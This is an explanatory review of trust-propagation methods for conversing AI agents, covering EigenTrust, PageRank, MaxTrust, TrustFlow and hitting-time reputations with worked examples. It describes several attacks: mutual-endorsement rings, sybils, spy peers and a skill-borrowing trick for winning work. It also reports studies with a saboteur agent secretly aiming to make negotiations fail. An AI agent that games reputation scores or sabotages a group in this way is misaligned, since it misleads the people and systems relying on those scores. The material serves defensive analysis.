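# Trust Propagation in Cyclic and Long-Running Agent Conversations

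## Trust, influence and loops in agent conversations

Trust propagation estimates how far one party should rely on another it has never judged, using ratings that parties have already given one another. If Alice relies on Bob, and Bob relies on Charlie, then Alice has some reason to rely on Charlie. Computer scientists developed these methods for the web and online communities. The same problem now arises among AI agents that exchange messages, but it is harder there because the agents reply to one another, so Bob's opinion of Charlie may have come from Alice in the first place.

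A language-model agent is a program built around a language model. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts: the model, a memory, a set of tools, and a decision procedure that selects the next action. That action can be sending a message to another agent.

Conversations between agents usually run in rounds. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate protocol in which three copies of one model first answer a question separately. In each later round, every copy receives the question, its own last answer and the last answers of the other two, and then answers again. By the second round of revision, each copy is reading text that its own first answer may have influenced.

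Some agents also carry information from one conversation to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for such a persistent agent: it keeps an identity across sessions, holds lasting records that it can alter, and uses those records in later action. An agent that runs once a day qualifies if yesterday's records affect what it does today, but one that runs continuously and wipes its records between requests does not. Dou and colleagues similarly distinguish a long task, which ends when its one objective is met, from a long-lived setting, which spans many tasks.

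Trust also needs repeated partners. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had the same five agents negotiate a series of different projects. After each game, every agent updated a private score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, and only those scores carried over to the next game. Repeated contact is less certain outside the laboratory. Moltbook, a social platform for agents only, has more than two million registered agents according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), but *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that much of the activity there lacks sustained exchange.

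### Trust, influence and accuracy

An agent's trust is the weight other agents give it. Its influence is how much it changes the outcome, and its accuracy is how often it is right. People often substitute one of these for another, and a small invented example shows the risk.

Three agents estimate how many days a software migration will take. X opens with 10 days, Y with 20 and Z with 30. Before the discussion, Y and Z both name X as the agent they rely on most. Z then repeats its figure in every round, and the group settles on 28. Without Z, the other two would have settled on 14. The migration takes 20 days, and Y has come closest on most earlier jobs too. So X was the most trusted, Z the most influential and Y the most accurate.

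Experiments with real models have produced each of these separations. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four models in a team, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. On five benchmarks the teams fell short of their best member by between 6.3 and 41.1 percent, and telling a team which member had the most expertise did not close the gap. The members tended to negotiate a middle position between the expert and everyone else. (The same habit limited the damage when one member was a saboteur.)

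Agents that are told who the expert is may not trust it, but the negotiation study recorded its agents' trust scores. One of the five agents had a secret goal of making the talks fail. The other four identified it in their scores within a few games, but without guidance on using the scores, they did not reach significantly more agreements than agents with no scores. Explicit guidance raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points.

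Agents can also influence each other when there is no correct answer. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) filled the memories of 24 agents with meaningless five-letter labels. A third of the agents used a large model, a third a medium one and a third a small one, all from the same family, and each model started with its own label. Pairs of agents then met at random, with one speaking a label and the other storing it. In all seven model families tested, the whole population most often adopted the strongest model's label. When three models of similar size but different families met, none clearly dominated.

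Whether a group of agents gains from talking depends on how closely their influence matches their competence. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds that agents cannot observe competence directly, so influence forms through substitutes, such as how confident an agent seems or how far it already agrees with the others. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record moved their models' answers more than a professional title did, which is encouraging if the track record is true. The evidence on conformity is less encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in panels of model judges without diversity, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they gave up a wrong one.

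### Chains and loops

Trust along a chain is easy to score by multiplying the trust values of its links. *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks* (Hang, Wang and Singh, 2008) gives an example in which Alice trusts Bob at 0.8 and Bob trusts Charlie at 0.7, so Alice's derived trust in Charlie is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Each extra link lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, which fits the intuition that a recommendation weakens as it passes from person to person. When several chains lead to the same person, the method needs a second rule to combine them, such as adding the products or keeping the largest.

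Suppose three agents depend on one another. A planner splits its trust equally between a researcher and a critic. The researcher gives all its trust to the planner, and the critic gives all its trust to the researcher.

Suppose we calculate the planner's trust in the researcher by multiplying along each route and adding up the routes. The direct route contributes 0.5, and the route through the critic contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A third route goes from the planner to the researcher, back to the planner, and to the researcher again, contributing 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is now 1.25 on a scale where complete trust is 1, and routes can keep going round the loop. Routes of up to ten steps add up to 4.125. After that, each further step adds about 0.4, so the sum over the infinitely many possible routes has no limit.

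One response is to forbid loops. The method in *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang and Bhuiyan, 2008) combines chains and parallel routes while keeping track of uncertainty, but it requires a trust graph without cycles. Another response is to change the rule for combining routes. *Trust Management for the Semantic Web* (Richardson, Agrawal and Domingos, 2003) points out that keeping only the largest product makes loops harmless, because going round a loop multiplies the product by at most 1 and so can never increase it. The planner's trust in the researcher would then be 0.5. The drawback is that agreement among several sources adds no trust, and one source's strong endorsement is enough for a claim to be accepted.

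### Two graphs of one exchange

Whether this example contains a loop depends partly on how one draws the conversation. Suppose the three agents exchange six messages while deciding how many servers to buy.

| Message | Sender | Content | Draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Proposes 40 servers | – |
| 2 | Researcher | Reports that peak load needs 50 | 1 |
| 3 | Critic | Objects that the load data look old | 2 |
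| 4 | Planner | Raises the order to 50, asks for fresh data | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Researcher | Withdraws 50, reports 45 | 4 |
| 6 | Critic | Accepts 45 | 5 |

The interaction graph has one node per agent and an arrow from each agent to every agent it listens to. Here, it has three nodes and four arrows: planner to researcher, planner to critic, researcher to planner, and critic to researcher. These arrows form two loops, one between the planner and the researcher and one through all three agents.

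The time-unrolled graph has one node per message, with an arrow from each message to every later message that draws on it. It has six nodes and six arrows: 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 6. No loop remains, because message 2 cannot depend on the later message 5. If the agents also remember their own earlier messages, the graph gains arrows from 1 to 4, 2 to 5, and 3 to 6, which also run forward in time.

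Statisticians who study causes in time-series data use the same two kinds of graph. In the tutorial *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), the "full graph" shows every variable at every moment and never has cycles, while the "summary graph" shows only which variables affect which and can have cycles. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a claim in an agent's reply back through a loop-free graph of earlier turns to the user or system message it came from.

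Unrolling does not remove the problem. The graph grows with every message, and Butler and colleagues call the full graph intractable for all but the shortest series. The graph also has no node for the researcher, only nodes for messages 2 and 5. Giving the researcher one score requires merging those nodes, which brings the loop back. Merging also assumes that the researcher who wrote message 5 is much the same source as the one who wrote message 2, which may be false for an agent that learns between messages.

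### The trust matrix and its fixed point

Methods that accept loops start from a trust matrix, a table whose row for each agent shows how that agent divides one unit of trust among the others. For the three agents it is:

| Trust given by | to planner | to researcher | to critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Researcher | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row sums to 1, so the matrix records only relative trust. The critic's row would be the same even if the critic rated the researcher barely reliable and the planner worthless.

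A random walk starts at one agent and moves to another at each step, with the probabilities given in the current agent's row. From the planner, it moves to the researcher or the critic with equal chance. From the critic, it can only move to the researcher. The sum over all routes is replaced by the probability of being at each agent after many steps. These probabilities total 1 at every step, however many loops the walk has made.

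| Steps from the planner | At planner | At researcher | At critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.188 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The last row is a fixed point: one more step leaves it as it was. In words, each agent's trust score equals the scores of the agents that trust it, each multiplied by the share of trust that agent passes on. In symbols, write T(i, j) for the share of trust that agent i gives agent j, and s(j) for the trust score of agent j. Then

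s(j) = Σᵢ s(i) T(i, j), or in matrix form s = sT, with the scores adding up to 1.

For the three agents this gives s(planner) = s(researcher), s(critic) = ½ s(planner), and s(researcher) = ½ s(planner) + s(critic). The definition is circular, since every score depends on other scores, but the equations have only one solution that adds up to 1. The planner and researcher each score 0.4, and the critic scores 0.2.

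That is not true of every matrix. As Richardson and colleagues note, the walk settles if the network is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means the walker can get from any agent to any other. Aperiodic means the lengths of the loops have no common divisor above 1. The example meets both conditions, with loops of two and three steps. Two agents that trust only each other fail the second condition because the walker alternates between them forever, so its position depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Richardson and colleagues also let the walker jump back to its starting user with a fixed probability at each step, which gives every user a personal set of scores. PageRank, which ranks web pages, and EigenTrust, which scores members of file-sharing networks, use similar jumps.

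The trust matrix does not record whether an agent's answers were correct, so the scores reflect accuracy only if the ratings do. With the same ratings, the planner and the researcher would each score 0.4 even if both had been wrong about everything. The scores also do not show whose figure was used in the server order.

### Loops, revisions and echo chambers

Loops can also create what Hang and colleagues call a "rumor problem", in which Alice trusts Charlie on Bob's word while Bob trusts Charlie on Alice's, so neither has any evidence. Richardson and colleagues note that where loops affect the result, a user may be able to change how far others trust her by changing her own ratings. In the example, if the researcher moves half its trust from the planner to the critic, which passes all its trust back, the researcher's score rises from 0.40 to 0.44, although no other agent has changed its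 rating of the researcher.

Trust scores handle revisions poorly because they apply to agents rather than to individual statements. In message 5 the researcher withdrew the figure of 50, but the planner's order in message 4 still relies on it, and the trust matrix has not changed. Persistent memory makes this worse. Ding and colleagues describe systems in which deleting a record from the main store leaves its content in summaries and other derived copies, where a later conversation can retrieve it.

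An echo chamber forms when one piece of evidence arrives by several routes and is counted as several pieces. After message 6, the planner can count two colleagues in favor of 45 servers, although the critic took the number from the researcher. This can happen without a loop. In a loop-free network that Hang and colleagues worked through, the evidence about an agent was 70 good experiences and 5 bad ones, but adding up every route gave 118 and 10. In the debates that Batra and colleagues ran, three agents together were worth close to one independent opinion. The debating agents also gave unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents that had reconsidered the same questions alone.

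## How EigenTrust and PageRank score circular trust

EigenTrust turns the ratings that members of a network give one another into one trust score per member. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it for file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files directly from strangers' computers and some strangers supplied fake files. PageRank, which Google's founders had devised a few years earlier, solves almost the same equation. Both methods use random jumps, or restarts, to ensure a single answer even when the network contains loops or closed groups.

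### From ratings to a trust matrix

After each dealing with agent j, agent i records whether the result was satisfactory. In file sharing, an unsatisfactory download was fake, damaged or interrupted. The raw rating is a difference:

r(i, j) = satisfactory dealings − unsatisfactory dealings.

EigenTrust then sets negative ratings to zero and divides each agent's ratings by their total:

c(i, j) = max(r(i, j), 0) / Σₖ max(r(i, k), 0).

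These shares form the trust matrix, which Kamvar and colleagues call C. The division stops a malicious agent from handing out arbitrarily high ratings, because every agent has exactly one unit of trust to give. The matrix for the planner, researcher and critic could have come from these invented records:

| Rating agent | Rated agent | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Difference | Share of trust |
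|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Researcher | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Planner | Critic | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Researcher | Planner | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Researcher | Critic | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| Critic | Researcher | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic | Planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the shares lose two kinds of information, and the table shows both losses. The researcher gives the critic a share of zero after mostly bad dealings, and the critic gives the planner the same share without ever having dealt with it. The shares are also only relative, so the critic gives the researcher all its trust after just three good results out of five.

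Subtracting unsatisfactory dealings from satisfactory ones also hides the satisfaction rate. The planner trusts the researcher and the critic equally, although the researcher satisfied it in 75 percent of their dealings and the critic in 88 percent. The difference depends on the number of dealings as well as their quality, so a busy agent can score as high as a more accurate one.

Some later designs keep part of this information alongside the EigenTrust score. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, also gives each agent a local reputation based on its success rate. The counts used to calculate that rate shrink over time, so an inactive agent keeps its reputation but with less evidence to support it. The agent's voting weight combines the local reputation with the EigenTrust score.

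### Asking friends of friends

An agent can widen its view by asking the agents it trusts about everyone else, and weighting each answer by its trust in the agent that gave it:

t(i, k) = Σⱼ c(i, j) c(j, k).

Each round of asking, first friends of friends and then their friends, advances the random walk by one step, so the planner, the researcher and the critic all end up with the same scores. Kamvar and colleagues interpret these scores as the whole system's trust in each member. An agent can still combine them with its own experience, which helps it avoid a partner that treats it badly but treats everyone else well.

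EigenTrust assumes that peers who supply honest files are also likely to give honest ratings. These are separate traits, though, and one of the attacks in the 2003 simulations uses peers that supply good files but rate dishonestly.

### The restart, and the relation to PageRank

The full EigenTrust equation is

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

Here t is the list of trust scores, and Cᵀ is the trust matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The random walker follows the ratings with probability 1 − a and jumps to a pre-trusted agent with probability a, the restart probability. The list p gives each pre-trusted agent's share of those jumps. The equation can be solved by substituting p for t on the right-hand side, computing a new t, and repeating with each new t until the scores stop changing.

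With a = 0.2 and a restart that is equally likely to land on any of the three agents, the equations are:

- planner = 0.8 × researcher + 0.067
- researcher = 0.8 × (0.5 × planner + critic) + 0.067
- critic = 0.8 × 0.5 × planner + 0.067

The table compares their solution with the scores under other restarts.

| Restart | Planner | Researcher | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
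| a = 0.2, to all three equally | 0.384 | 0.396 | 0.220 |
| a = 0.2, to the planner only | 0.472 | 0.340 | 0.189 |
| a = 0.2, to the critic only | 0.302 | 0.377 | 0.321 |

The uniform restart breaks the tie between the planner and the researcher and raises the critic's score slightly. Restarting to a single agent changes the scores more. With the same ratings, the critic scores 0.189 when the planner is the only pre-trusted agent and 0.321 when the critic is. Choosing the pre-trusted agents therefore requires a judgment about trust that cannot come from the ratings. Kamvar and colleagues stress that pre-trusted agents must not belong to a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers.

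Substituting the equation into itself shows what the restart does to loops:

t = a[p + (1 − a)Cᵀp + (1 − a)²(Cᵀ)²p + …].

The weight of a route of k steps from the pre-trusted agents is now multiplied by (1 − a)ᵏ. With a = 0.2, ten steps reduce the weight to about 11 percent, and each trip round the two-step loop between planner and researcher multiplies it by a further 0.64. The sum over all routes, which had no limit when the planner just added them up, is now exactly 1. Routes that go round a loop still count, so agents can still raise their scores by endorsing one another.

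Gleich (2014), in *PageRank beyond the Web*, defines PageRank for any such matrix as x = αPx + (1 − α)v. This is the EigenTrust equation with α = 1 − a, P = Cᵀ and v = p. (It also gives the influence weights in one version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change.)

The two methods use different inputs in the equation. PageRank usually splits a page's trust equally among the pages it links to, and its restart can land on any page. EigenTrust divides an agent's trust based on its experience with other agents, and restarts only at the pre-trusted agents. Restarting at a few nodes gives what Gleich calls a localized measure, where scores are high near those nodes and can be close to zero elsewhere.

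The methods also differ in how they treat agents that have rated nobody above zero. Such an agent has no trust to divide, so EigenTrust uses p as its row. For a page without outgoing links, Google's founders filled the empty row with equal shares for every page. The choice can matter a great deal when many rows are empty, and *Deeper Inside PageRank* (Langville and Meyer, 2004) reports that pages without outgoing links make up 80 percent of some web collections. In a network where most agents never rate anyone, EigenTrust would treat each of those agents as if it endorsed the pre-trusted ones.

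No value of a is correct in general. Google's founders used α = 0.85, which means a = 0.15. A larger a makes the computation faster but uses less of the information in the links. With a = 0.2, the walker follows four ratings on average between restarts, and with a = 1 it would follow none. Langville and Meyer warn that slightly different values of a can produce very different rankings.

### When the scores settle

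Without a restart, the ratings may not determine the scores. In *Extending Eigentrust with the Max-Plus Algebra*, Afanador, Oren and colleagues (2019) give an example in which two agents trust themselves and each other, and a third trusts only itself. Repeated multiplication converges in this example, although they conclude that convergence is not guaranteed. However, the split of trust between the pair and the third agent never changes, so if the third agent starts with all the trust, it ends with all of it.

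In another example, the scores converge to a single result that is of little use. One agent places all its trust in itself, while the others pass some of theirs toward it. That agent ends with a score of 1 and the others with 0. A closed group of several agents can absorb all the trust in the same way.

Periodic loops, such as two agents that trust only each other, cause a third failure. If one of the two starts with all the trust, a uniform restart with a = 0.2 shrinks the gap between their scores from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, as both scores approach 0.5.

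The restart removes all three problems, which can be proved by comparing any two sets of scores for the same network. Their total difference is the sum of the absolute differences between each agent's two scores. Multiplying by Cᵀ passes each agent's difference on to others in shares that sum to 1, so the total cannot grow. Multiplying by 1 − a then shrinks it, and the restart term cancels because it is the same for both sets. With a = 0.2, the total difference falls to at most 80 percent of its previous value in each round. Only one fixed point can exist, because the difference between two fixed points would have to shrink even though neither set of scores changes.

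Gleich bounds the total error after k rounds by 2(1 − a)ᵏ when the iteration starts at p. With a = 0.2, the error falls below 0.001 within 35 rounds. Langville and Meyer estimate that a precision of one millionth takes about 85 rounds at a = 0.15. EigenTrust often needs far fewer rounds in practice. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores stopped changing noticeably in under ten rounds.

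Kamvar and colleagues justify convergence differently, stating that the restart makes the matrix irreducible and aperiodic. This claim is too strong when the restart leads to only a few agents, because the walker may have no route to some of the others. The scores still converge, because Gleich's result holds for any restart vector, but an agent scores zero if no chain of trust leads to it from the pre-trusted agents. This shuts out an isolated malicious group, but also an honest newcomer.

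Afanador and colleagues propose MaxTrust, a repair that doesn't use a restart. It uses max-plus algebra, which replaces addition with taking the larger of two numbers, and multiplication with addition. The value of a route is the sum of its links' values, and the method uses the best route instead of the total over all routes. A missing link has the value minus infinity, which distinguishes it from zero trust. MaxTrust also splits a disconnected network into connected blocks and solves each in turn.

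In max-plus algebra, the highest average trust per step around any loop determines the long-run scores. For the three agents, the loop between planner and researcher averages (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and the loop through all three averages (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.83, so the longer loop determines the scores. The planner scores 0.17 higher than the researcher and 0.33 higher than the critic. Only these gaps are meaningful, because the scores are no longer shares that add up to 1.

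Afanador and colleagues compared MaxTrust with EigenTrust on small simulated networks of routers, some of them malicious. They measured how far each method's scores were from those implied by the final trust matrix, averaged over 100 time steps and 100 runs. MaxTrust was closer in all nine combinations of network shape and scenario. In fixed tree-shaped networks, for example, the distance was 0.068 for MaxTrust and 1.106 for EigenTrust. However, the comparison left out EigenTrust's restart, the feature that deals with disconnected groups. The distance measures convergence and does not show whether either method identified the malicious routers.

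### The 2003 simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in a simulated file-sharing network. The main experiments used 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and varied the share of malicious peers from 0 to 70 percent of the network. Good peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5 percent of the time. Malicious peers always supplied bad files and connected to the ten best-connected peers to receive as many requests as possible.

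When several peers offered a requested file, the simulation picked one with probability proportional to its trust score. One time in ten, it instead picked a peer with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build a reputation. It recomputed the scores after every 50 rounds of requests.

With EigenTrust, about 10 percent of downloads were bad when the malicious peers acted separately, and the result hardly changed when they formed a ring in which each gave all its trust to the next. With 40 percent of peers malicious, around 87 percent of downloads were bad without a reputation system, compared with around 10 percent with EigenTrust. Kamvar and colleagues credit this result to the pre-trusted peers, without whom the ring would have raised its members' scores sharply.

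Two subtler attacks were more effective. In the first, 20 malicious peers in a network of 73 supplied good files part of the time. They did the most damage when half their files were good, which made 28 percent of all downloads bad. In the second, some malicious peers acted as spies. They supplied only good files, earned trust, and passed it to accomplices that supplied only bad ones. For about 500 good uploads, the second attack produced around 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 for the first. The spies supplied good files but rated other peers dishonestly, and the method assumes that peers are unlikely to do both.

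The 70 percent figure comes from simulations that assumed the scores were computed correctly. In a real network, peers cannot be trusted to compute their own scores, so EigenTrust assigns each peer several "score managers" to compute its score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues note that a malicious group making up more than 40 percent of the network could influence that vote.

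EigenTrust also has no defense against a peer that supplies a virus once in every hundred files. Large numbers of sybils could also take over the one request in ten reserved for peers with no reputation. Kamvar and colleagues suggest requiring new peers to solve a puzzle that computers cannot solve, but this does not help in a network whose legitimate members are programs.

A smaller experiment shows that trust can diverge widely from accuracy even without an attacker. Twenty good peers with the same error rate shared files, and each request went to the most trusted peer that could serve it. Over time, one peer, different in each run, came to receive nearly all the requests it could answer. Choosing peers at random, with probability proportional to trust, prevented this. An orchestrator that always delegates to its highest-scoring agent would be using the first selection rule.

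### TrustFlow and reputation by topic

A single score also hides how an agent's performance varies between kinds of work. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) examined 14 agents on AppWorld, a public benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. Phone tasks, payments and music each had a different best agent.

Several recent designs adapt PageRank or EigenTrust to agents. *Internet 3.0* (Krishnamachari and Rajesh, 2025) scores an agent by combining how often other agents call it with how well its work turns out. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) runs EigenTrust separately for each topic and uses evidence from other topics to adjust the restart vector p. Because p then depends on the scores, the earlier proof no longer suffices. It works again if any change in the scores produces a smaller total change in p.

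*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026), written by an employee of the agent company robutler.ai, replaces each agent's single reputation score with a vector, or list of numbers. The vector lies in an embedding space, where a language model represents texts as vectors and similar texts have similar directions. The direction of a reputation vector shows what the agent is good at, and its length shows how much trust the agent has gathered. A user's request is also a vector in this space, so a search can rank agents by how strongly their reputations point toward the request.

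The transfer rule is

R(j) = α Σᵢ w(i, j) f(R(i), e(i, j)) + (1 − α)B(j) + X(j).

R(j) is the reputation of agent j, and w(i, j) is the share of agent i's dealings that went to j, with paid work counting three times as much. The vector e(i, j) represents the subject of those dealings. B(j) replaces the restart. It comes from agent j's own public content, weighted by engagement and quality, so TrustFlow has no pre-trusted agents in the EigenTrust sense. X(j) adds outside evidence, such as web authority.

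The function f decides how much of the sender's reputation passes along. Suppose the sender's reputation is 0.6 in medicine and 0.2 in coding, and the interaction concerned both, with e = (0.8, 0.6). Three of the functions that Seliuchenko tested give these results:

| Function | How it works | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Passes on only the part of the reputation that points in the interaction's direction | 0.48 | 0.36 |
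| Squared gating | Multiplies each component by the square of the matching component of e | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Scalar gating | Multiplies the whole reputation by its alignment with the interaction | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Projection passes on more coding reputation than the sender has, because a sender strong in medicine vouches for the whole mixture.

Convergence follows from the same argument as before, using the distance between two reputation vectors instead of the difference between two scores, summed over all agents. If f never increases a distance, each agent passes on its own distance in outgoing shares that sum to 1, and α shrinks the total. Seliuchenko's proof sketch assumes that the shares arriving at one agent sum to at most 1, which fails for any agent that several others rely on heavily. Summing over all agents repairs the proof. Scalar gating can increase a distance by a factor of up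 to 2/√3, or about 1.155, but at the default α = 0.85 the product of α and this factor is about 0.98. This is below 1, so the scores still converge.

TrustFlow also accepts negative ratings, which EigenTrust discards. An agent can flag another as harmful or a spammer, and the update then subtracts β times the trust that flows along the flags. The total difference can then grow by a factor of 1 + β before α shrinks it, so convergence is guaranteed if α(1 + β) < 1. Seliuchenko uses α = 0.85 and β = 0.15, which gives 0.9775. Because this is close to 1, the error is only guaranteed to halve within 31 rounds, compared with five without flags. In the tests, flagging two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60 to 66 percent and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged.

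### What the TrustFlow benchmark measures

The synthetic benchmark has 50 agents in eight fields, linked by 70 interactions with readable text and 612 "blind" ones whose content is hidden. TrustFlow gives the blind interactions less weight and estimates their topics from the two agents' profiles. Ten search queries each return five agents, and precision is the share of returned agents whose main field matches the query.

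| Function | 70 readable interactions | 70 readable and 612 blind | 156 readable interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 68% | 78% | 78% |
| Squared gating | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Scalar gating | 74% | 62% | 88% |

Scalar gating reached 98 percent on the densest readable network when an agent's secondary field also counted as a match. It did worst with blind interactions because guessed topics often closed the gate. Seliuchenko concludes that the amount of interaction data matters more than the choice of function.

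Precision here means finding an agent in the right field, not necessarily one that does good work. Each agent's public description feeds into its reputation, so part of the result may come from the descriptions alone. The tests compare variants of TrustFlow with one another and include no PageRank baseline.

The attacks changed precision very little from its starting value of 78 percent:

| Attack | Precision |
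|---|---|
| Two finance agents boost each other and spam agents in other fields | 78% |
| Two medical agents boost each other and spam other medical agents | 74% |
| A malicious agent sends trust through a clean intermediary to a popular agent | 78% |
| Five finance agents endorse one another in a ring | 80% |

With ten queries and five places each, one place is worth two percentage points, so the worst attack changed the result by two places out of 50. The measure could also miss a successful attack, because if the finance ring pushed its members to the top of a finance search, they would count as correct answers. In the test with the intermediary, trust flowed away from the malicious agent, so the scheme could not have raised that agent's score in ordinary PageRank either. The attackers' own ranks, which stayed in the bottom 30 percent, are better evidence.

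Xia and Wang found a more damaging attack on trust that varies by skill. Programs check the outcome of each task in their setting, so the attack doesn't rely on false ratings. Few agents have a long record in every skill, so the system also uses results from related skills. It estimates an agent's ability as a weighted average of the agent's results, with full weight for the skill in question and less for related ones.

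An attacker can build a perfect record in one easy skill and have no record in the target skill. If the weight for related skills is 0.1 and the attacker has one success, its estimated competence in the target skill is (0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1) = 1. The weight cancels, so lowering it does not help. A competent agent with 19 successes in 20 attempts at the target skill, and no other record, scores 0.95 and loses the work to the attacker. In Xia and Wang's test, this attack raised the average gap in competence between the best agent and the chosen one from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1.

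Refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct record in the target skill limits the damage, though an attacker can get around the rule with some effort. Separate scores may also help too little to justify the risk. Xia and Wang found that such scores help only when agents differ widely, evidence for each skill is scarce and the skills are correlated. They found only a small gain for the real AppWorld agents.

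## How mutual endorsement inflates a trust score

PageRank and EigenTrust count paths that contain loops, so an agent can raise its own score by choosing whom it endorses. In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) showed how these gains arise and proposed a score that removes them.

### Reaching an agent and returning to it

Restarts cut the random walk into separate trips. A trip visits 1/a agents on average, counting repeat visits. An agent's score is its share of all visits:

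score = a × (chance that a trip reaches the agent) × (expected visits once reached).

An agent's own ratings affect how many times the walker visits it, but not the chance of reaching it, because they matter only after the walker has arrived. If r is the chance that a walker leaving the agent comes back before the next restart, the expected number of visits once the walker arrives is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

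If agents cannot rate themselves, the quickest way back takes two steps, to a partner and back again. When the agent and its partner trust only each other, the walker returns unless a restart interrupts it, so r = (1 − a)². No arrangement can do better, and the expected number of visits is then

1/(1 − (1 − a)²).

At a = 0.15 this is 1/0.2775, or about 3.6. Without a loop, each trip that reaches the agent visits it once, so the loop can multiply the agent's score by at most about 3.6. At a = 0.2 the limit is about 2.8.

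In the three-agent example with a = 0.2 and a restart to all three equally, the critic gives all its trust to the researcher. Suppose the critic moves all of that trust to the planner, which already gives half of its own trust to the critic.

| Critic trusts | Chance of reaching critic | Chance of return | Expected visits | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.686 | 0.376 | 1.60 | 0.220 |
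| Planner | 0.686 | 0.471 | 1.89 | 0.259 |

The critic's score rises because the route back is shorter. The same change lowers the researcher's score from 0.396 to 0.259, equal to the critic's.

A partner that trusted only the critic would help it more. If the critic created a sybil that received no restarts, and the two trusted only each other, the chance of return would be 0.64. The critic would then score 0.381, more than twice the planner's 0.176.

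The formula also helps settle a disagreement about EigenTrust. In the 2003 simulations, a ring of malicious peers that trusted one another did little more damage than the same peers acting separately. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) calls that evaluation flawed and reports that when a group of users give one another top ratings, every member's score rises. In a simulated market, one sybil measurably raised the attacker's score, and 50 more than doubled it.

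Both results can be right, because a loop multiplies whatever trust enters it. The malicious peers in the 2003 simulations always supplied bad files and received no restarts, so they had little trust to multiply. A loop therefore helps an agent more if it does some decent work. The simulations also counted bad downloads, whereas Traupman measured the attacker's score.

Mutual endorsement benefits a pre-trusted agent even more. In Traupman's tests, sybils endorsed by a pre-trusted user scored nine times higher, on average, than sybils endorsed by an ordinary one. Creating them lowered the pre-trusted user's own score by only about 5 percent.

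### Hitting time

Hopcroft and Sheldon's fix is to define an agent's reputation as the probability p that a random walk reaches it before the next restart, regardless of how many times the walk visits it. The method is named after the hitting time, the number of steps until the walk first reaches the agent. The expected hitting time is (1 − p)/(ap), where a is the probability of restarting at each step, so for a given a, either p or the expected hitting time determines the other.

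These reputations do not add up to 1, since one trip can reach several agents. For the three agents they are:

| Ratings | Planner | Researcher | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.686 |
| Critic trusts only the planner | 0.867 | 0.686 | 0.686 |

The critic can no longer raise its own score, but it has still matched the researcher's by withdrawing its trust. Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that an agent can take away only the part of another's reputation that comes from trips that pass through the first agent before reaching the second. Here that part is 0.373, so the critic could lower the researcher's reputation to 0.467 at worst. This limit also means that an agent can't overtake another with at least twice its reputation by changing only its own ratings.

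Hitting time takes more computation than PageRank. Hopcroft and Sheldon's algorithm first computes the PageRank scores, then simulates walks from each agent and measures the fraction that restart before returning to that agent. An agent's reputation is its PageRank score multiplied by this fraction and divided by the restart probability, a.

Traupman proposes a different repair, in which the walker may not visit any agent twice between restarts, so loops add nothing to an agent's score. But the walker's next step then depends on where it has already been, so the simple fixed-point equation no longer applies and Traupman estimates the scores by simulation.

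### Sybils and personalized scores

Under hitting time, sybils can still help an agent by capturing restarts. In a network of 1,000 agents with a uniform restart and a = 0.2, an agent reached by 1 percent of trips has a reputation of 0.01. If the agent adds 1,000 sybils that trust only it, and stops trusting anyone else, half of all trips begin at a sybil and 80 percent of those reach the agent. Its reputation rises to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.405, while everyone else's falls by at least half.

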